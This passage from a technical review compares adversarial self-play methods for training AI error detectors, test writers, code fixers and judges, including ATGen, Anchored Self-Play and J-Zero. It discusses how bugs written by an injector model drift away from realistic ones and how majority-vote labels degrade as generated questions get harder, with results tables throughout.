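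It is also unclear whether the model caught more errors. Wang and colleagues report accuracy and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall for one of the two kinds of step, correct or incorrect. If the MATH500 test had equal numbers of each, the two scores imply that accuracy on one kind stayed at about 81% while accuracy on the other rose from about 30% to 54%. They don't specify which kind is which, so the model either detected far more errors or detected no more than before and raised far fewer false alarms.

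The researchers did not compare the game with one that used a frozen misleading critic. The nearest control is a model trained for two rounds, with the same budget, on its own correct solutions. Its F1 score for error detection on MATH500 rose from 64.4% to 67.4%, compared with 71.4% for the game. The training algorithm also mattered, because when they used the same game records with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, the prover's MATH500 score fell to 46.0%, below its starting score.

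### How much an adapting supply of bugs adds

*ATGEN* (Li, Dai et al., 2025) compares a changing supply of bugs with a fixed one. Its learner reads a programming problem and a faulty program, then writes a test consisting of an input and the expected output. The learner succeeds if that output is correct and the program fails the test, so it is less likely to succeed by luck than a critic that only flags an error.

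The adversary, GPT-4o-mini, doesn't learn. It attempts the programming problem repeatedly without being asked to make mistakes, and the system looks for an attempt that passes the learner's latest test but fails the full set of human-written tests. If the system finds one, that program replaces the previous one. Only the selection of these natural bugs adapts to the learner. Li and colleagues chose this method because they feared that deliberately planted bugs would teach the learner to detect artificial flaws.

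The table gives the percentage of bugs the learner exposed when tested on 911 programs with natural bugs. In adaptive mode, the system looks for a replacement only when the learner already exposes the current bug, and in unconditional mode it always looks for one.

| Training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| Fixed bugs | 30.0 | 34.0 |
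| Changing bugs, unconditional | 32.4 | 34.6 |
| Changing bugs, adaptive | 31.0 | 37.0 |

Reinforcement learning on fixed bugs accounts for most of the improvement. Changing the bugs adds 0.6 to 3.0 points, and each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. All four differences are positive, but the better mode differs between the two models. The comparison also doesn't equalize computation, since finding new bugs requires many extra programs.

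For the 7-billion-parameter model in adaptive mode, the gain was 3.3 points on the easiest third of the test, 3.0 on the middle third and 2.6 on the hardest. If subtler bugs had driven the gain, it should have been largest on the hardest third.

An adversary that doesn't learn can also run out of suitable bugs. The system found a qualifying program 17.1% of the time within 10 attempts per problem, 23.0% within 20, and 23.7% within 30. A trained injector could in principle keep producing harder bugs, but the bugs might become less realistic.

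### How planted bugs drift away from real ones

Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*. A single model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, both injects bugs and repairs them. As the injector, it can edit a correct program in any way as long as the program still runs and fails at least one test. As the fixer, it sees the task, the faulty program and the test output, and makes four repair attempts.

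The injector receives a reward of 1 if between 25% and 75% of the fixer's attempts succeed, −0.2 if all or none do, and −1 if the bug is invalid. With four attempts, every mixed result falls within that range, so a bug that the fixer repairs once earns the same reward as one it repairs three times.

On bugs that didn't come from the injector, the fixer improved early in training and then got worse, especially on bugs that people had planted or edited. The results between the injector and the fixer didn't show this decline. Later injectors wrote bugs that the same version of the fixer repaired less often, and later fixers repaired more of the bugs from a single version of the injector. A grid of these results would have suggested that both were improving. Tests can confirm that a bug is real, but not that a programmer or a language model would plausibly write it.

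To measure the drift, the researchers built BugSourceBench, which contains the same programming tasks with bugs from four sources:

- people who planted one to four small mistakes in correct programs
- people who edited a language model's failed solution while keeping it wrong
- Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, from failed attempts to solve the task
- gpt-oss-20b, a stronger model, also from failed attempts

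Only the two sets of unedited model failures consist of natural errors in the strict sense. The first set contains injected errors, although people wrote them. Each source has 127 test bugs.

### Anchoring the injector to real examples

Anchored Self-Play keeps the contest closer to realistic bugs by using a reference set of 900 bugs, drawn equally from the four sources. They come from the training tasks, not the test tasks.

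The first change rewards the injector for writing bugs that are more like the reference bugs than its recent ones were. A frozen model converts each edit (the difference between the correct and faulty programs) into a numerical summary of its content. The system averages the edit's similarity to its five nearest reference edits, subtracts the running average of this score for the injector's recent bugs, and adds a small multiple of the result to the reward.

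The second change is to the fixer's training data. The system sometimes replaces the injector's bug with a reference bug for the same task. The fixer still learns from its repair attempts, but the injector doesn't learn from these reference bugs because it didn't write them.

The table gives the percentage of test bugs that each model repaired in one attempt.

| Training | Planted by people | Edited by people | Qwen errors | gpt-oss errors | Average |
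|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 30.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 25.8 |
| Frozen injector | 58.3 | 30.7 | 10.2 | 12.6 | 27.9 |
| Ordinary self-play | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
| Anchored Self-Play | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

Anchoring helped most on natural errors. It raised the number of bugs repaired from 11 under ordinary self-play to 27 of the 127 Qwen errors, and from 16 to 27 of the 127 gpt-oss errors. On bugs planted by people, the gain was less than two bugs in 127.

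Ordinary self-play did better than no training even on bugs planted by people, so the drift appears as a fall from an earlier peak. The table probably understates the drift because Choi and colleagues chose each model's checkpoint using separate validation tasks. In another comparison, they list an average of only 20.9% for ordinary self-play and don't explain the difference. Results in that comparison were similar when the injector and fixer had separate weights, so sharing weights doesn't seem to cause the drift.

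### What caused the gain from anchoring

An adaptive injector added little unless its bugs also stayed realistic. The frozen-injector run is a strong control because it includes the reference bugs and uses 16 repair attempts per bug to roughly match the computation of self-play. Adding the reference bugs to ordinary self-play gave 29.5%, only 1.6 points more than the frozen injector. When the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, ordinary self-play scored 21.6%, slightly below the frozen injector's 22.3%, while Anchored Self-Play reached 30.5%.

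The two parts of the method work much better together. Mixing in reference bugs raises the average by 0.4 points over ordinary self-play and the similarity reward raises it by 1.8, but using both raises it by 7.0. Choi and colleagues suggest that the reward guides the injector while the reference bugs give the fixer continued practice. They didn't try selecting realistic bugs from a frozen injector, which would have shown how much of the gain depends on the injector learning.

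Forbidding unusual bugs worked less well. When the injector could make only small, valid changes to the program's structure, the fixer averaged 23.4%, worse than with no training. A fixer trained only on correct solutions to the reference bugs scored about 21.5%.

The choice of references affects which bugs the fixer learns to repair. References from people alone gave the best score on bugs planted by people, at 67.5%, but only 11.8% and 11.0% on the two sets of natural errors. References involving language models gave 13.4% and 17.3% on those sets. The printed overall averages for these two runs appear to be swapped. The individual scores average 32.0% for the human references and about 34.4% for the others.

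Anchoring helped less on bugs unlike the references. On DebugBench, a separate debugging benchmark, Anchored Self-Play scored 60.3%, 1.6 points above ordinary self-play. When the researchers trained on part of DebugBench and tested on the rest, the gap was 7.6 points. A developer should therefore collect references from the kind of work the critic will review. This may not require many references, since as few as 50 improved the results.

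All of these scores measure repair. A critic that only detects errors has an easier task and might respond differently, but its injector can drift in the same way if the validator checks only whether an error is real. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) applies a similar idea to question-writing by showing the model human-written examples and training on a mixture of human and synthetic problems.

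### Labels that get worse as questions get harder

Systems that write new questions can also deteriorate over rounds, but for a different reason. R-Zero has no answer key, so it labels its questions by majority vote, and those labels became less accurate as the questions became harder. An error injector usually starts from work known to be correct.

The reward makes this likely. Suppose a question has only two plausible answers and the solver makes nine independent attempts. If each attempt is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 98% of the time. At 60% the majority is right 73% of the time, and at 50% it is right only half the time. A reward that pushes the solver towards 50% accuracy therefore pushes the majority-vote labels towards chance. The effect is usually weaker when there are many possible wrong answers, because the correct one can still be the most common.

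In *AERO* (2026), another system that writes its own problems, the accuracy of majority-vote labels had fallen to 35.06% by the fifth round. The system's own labelling method, which has the model correct its answers independently, stayed more accurate but also declined.

Training a model on its own labels doesn't always make the labels worse. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model labeled an existing collection of problems, starting with easier ones, and its labels became more accurate over three rounds. The main danger seems to be generating harder questions faster than the labels can improve.

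### Ten rounds with a learning judge

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) replaces voting with a judge that learns during training. A challenger writes tasks, a solver answers them and the judge scores the answers. The solver's reward is this score, and the challenger's reward is higher when the score is low. The judge resembles a critic because it has to tell good work from bad, although no model plants errors.

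If the judge learned from its own scores, it could reinforce its mistakes. Chu and colleagues instead build pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how it was produced. In half the pairs, the solver's answer should be better than the challenger's, since only the solver trains to answer well. In the other half, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks should be better than the solver's direct answer.

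These assumptions do not always hold. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the pairs, excluding ties. The solver's answer won 87.9% of its comparisons in round 1 and about 66% in later rounds. The assembled answer won only 21.1% in round 1, passed 50% in round 4 and later reached 70–80%. With equal numbers of each kind of pair, only about 55% of the round 1 labels matched Claude's judgments.

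The judge still improved over ten rounds. Its average accuracy on RM-Bench, an independent test of judges, rose every round, from 92.6% to 94.0%. On hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more polished style, accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9%, while on easy pairs it fell from 97.4% to 96.7%. This resembles what a developer would want from a critic, which is better judgement where surface signs are misleading, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere.

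The solver also improved through all ten rounds. Its average rose from 44.9% to 54.4% on tasks with checkable results, and from 9.6% to 20.8% on open-ended tasks. With a frozen judge, progress was similar for three rounds and then levelled off, ending at 52.7% and 16.4%. The learning judge therefore accounts for less than half of the total gain, and its contribution came after progress with the frozen judge had levelled off. In the same experiments, R-Zero peaked in round 2.

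The result may depend on the models. All the figures above come from a solver with 4 billion parameters. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, J-Zero raised the combined average only from 30.6% to 31.7%.

### Comparison of systems

The table compares systems in which the adversary supplies errors, faulty programs or false criticisms. It leaves out R-Zero and J-Zero, whose adversaries write tasks. Gains are in percentage points, and totals are relative to the model before the contest.

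| System | What the learner does | Rounds and gains | Test errors | Fixed-injector control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPC | Detects errors | 2 rounds: +6.0, then +0.9 on ProcessBench | Natural | No |
| APRM | Detects errors | At least 3,000 steps, no scores by stage | Natural | No |
| Critic of Pahwa and colleagues | Detects security flaws | +5.5 in total | Flaws in four unseen applications | Yes: +1.5 with a frozen injector |
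| Prover-verifier games | Judges solutions | Several rounds: attackers needed more steps to succeed | Written by trained attackers | No |
| Hide and Seek Game (Zou and colleagues) | Explains errors | 600 steps, no scores by stage | Planted by its own injector | No |
| Critic-Discernment Game (Wang and colleagues) | Solves problems and judges criticisms | 2 rounds: −0.4, then +2.7 on MATH500 with Llama | Natural in the detection test, which has no score for round 1 | No |
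| ATGen (Li and colleagues) | Writes tests that expose bugs | No scores by round: +22.6 in total with the 7-billion-parameter model | Natural | Yes: +19.7 with fixed bugs, computation not matched |
| Anchored Self-Play (Choi and colleagues) | Repairs bugs | About 120 steps: +10.3 in total | Two natural sources, two written or edited by people | Yes: +2.1 with a frozen injector and similar computation |
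| Self-play SWE-RL | Repairs bugs | No scores by round: +10.4 in total on SWE-bench Verified | Real software issues | Partly: a fixed stock of bugs, with training on repair only |
| SWE-growth | Repairs bugs | +1.7 in round 1, +1.5 in round 2, then a plateau | Real software issues | No: the frozen models only selected tasks |
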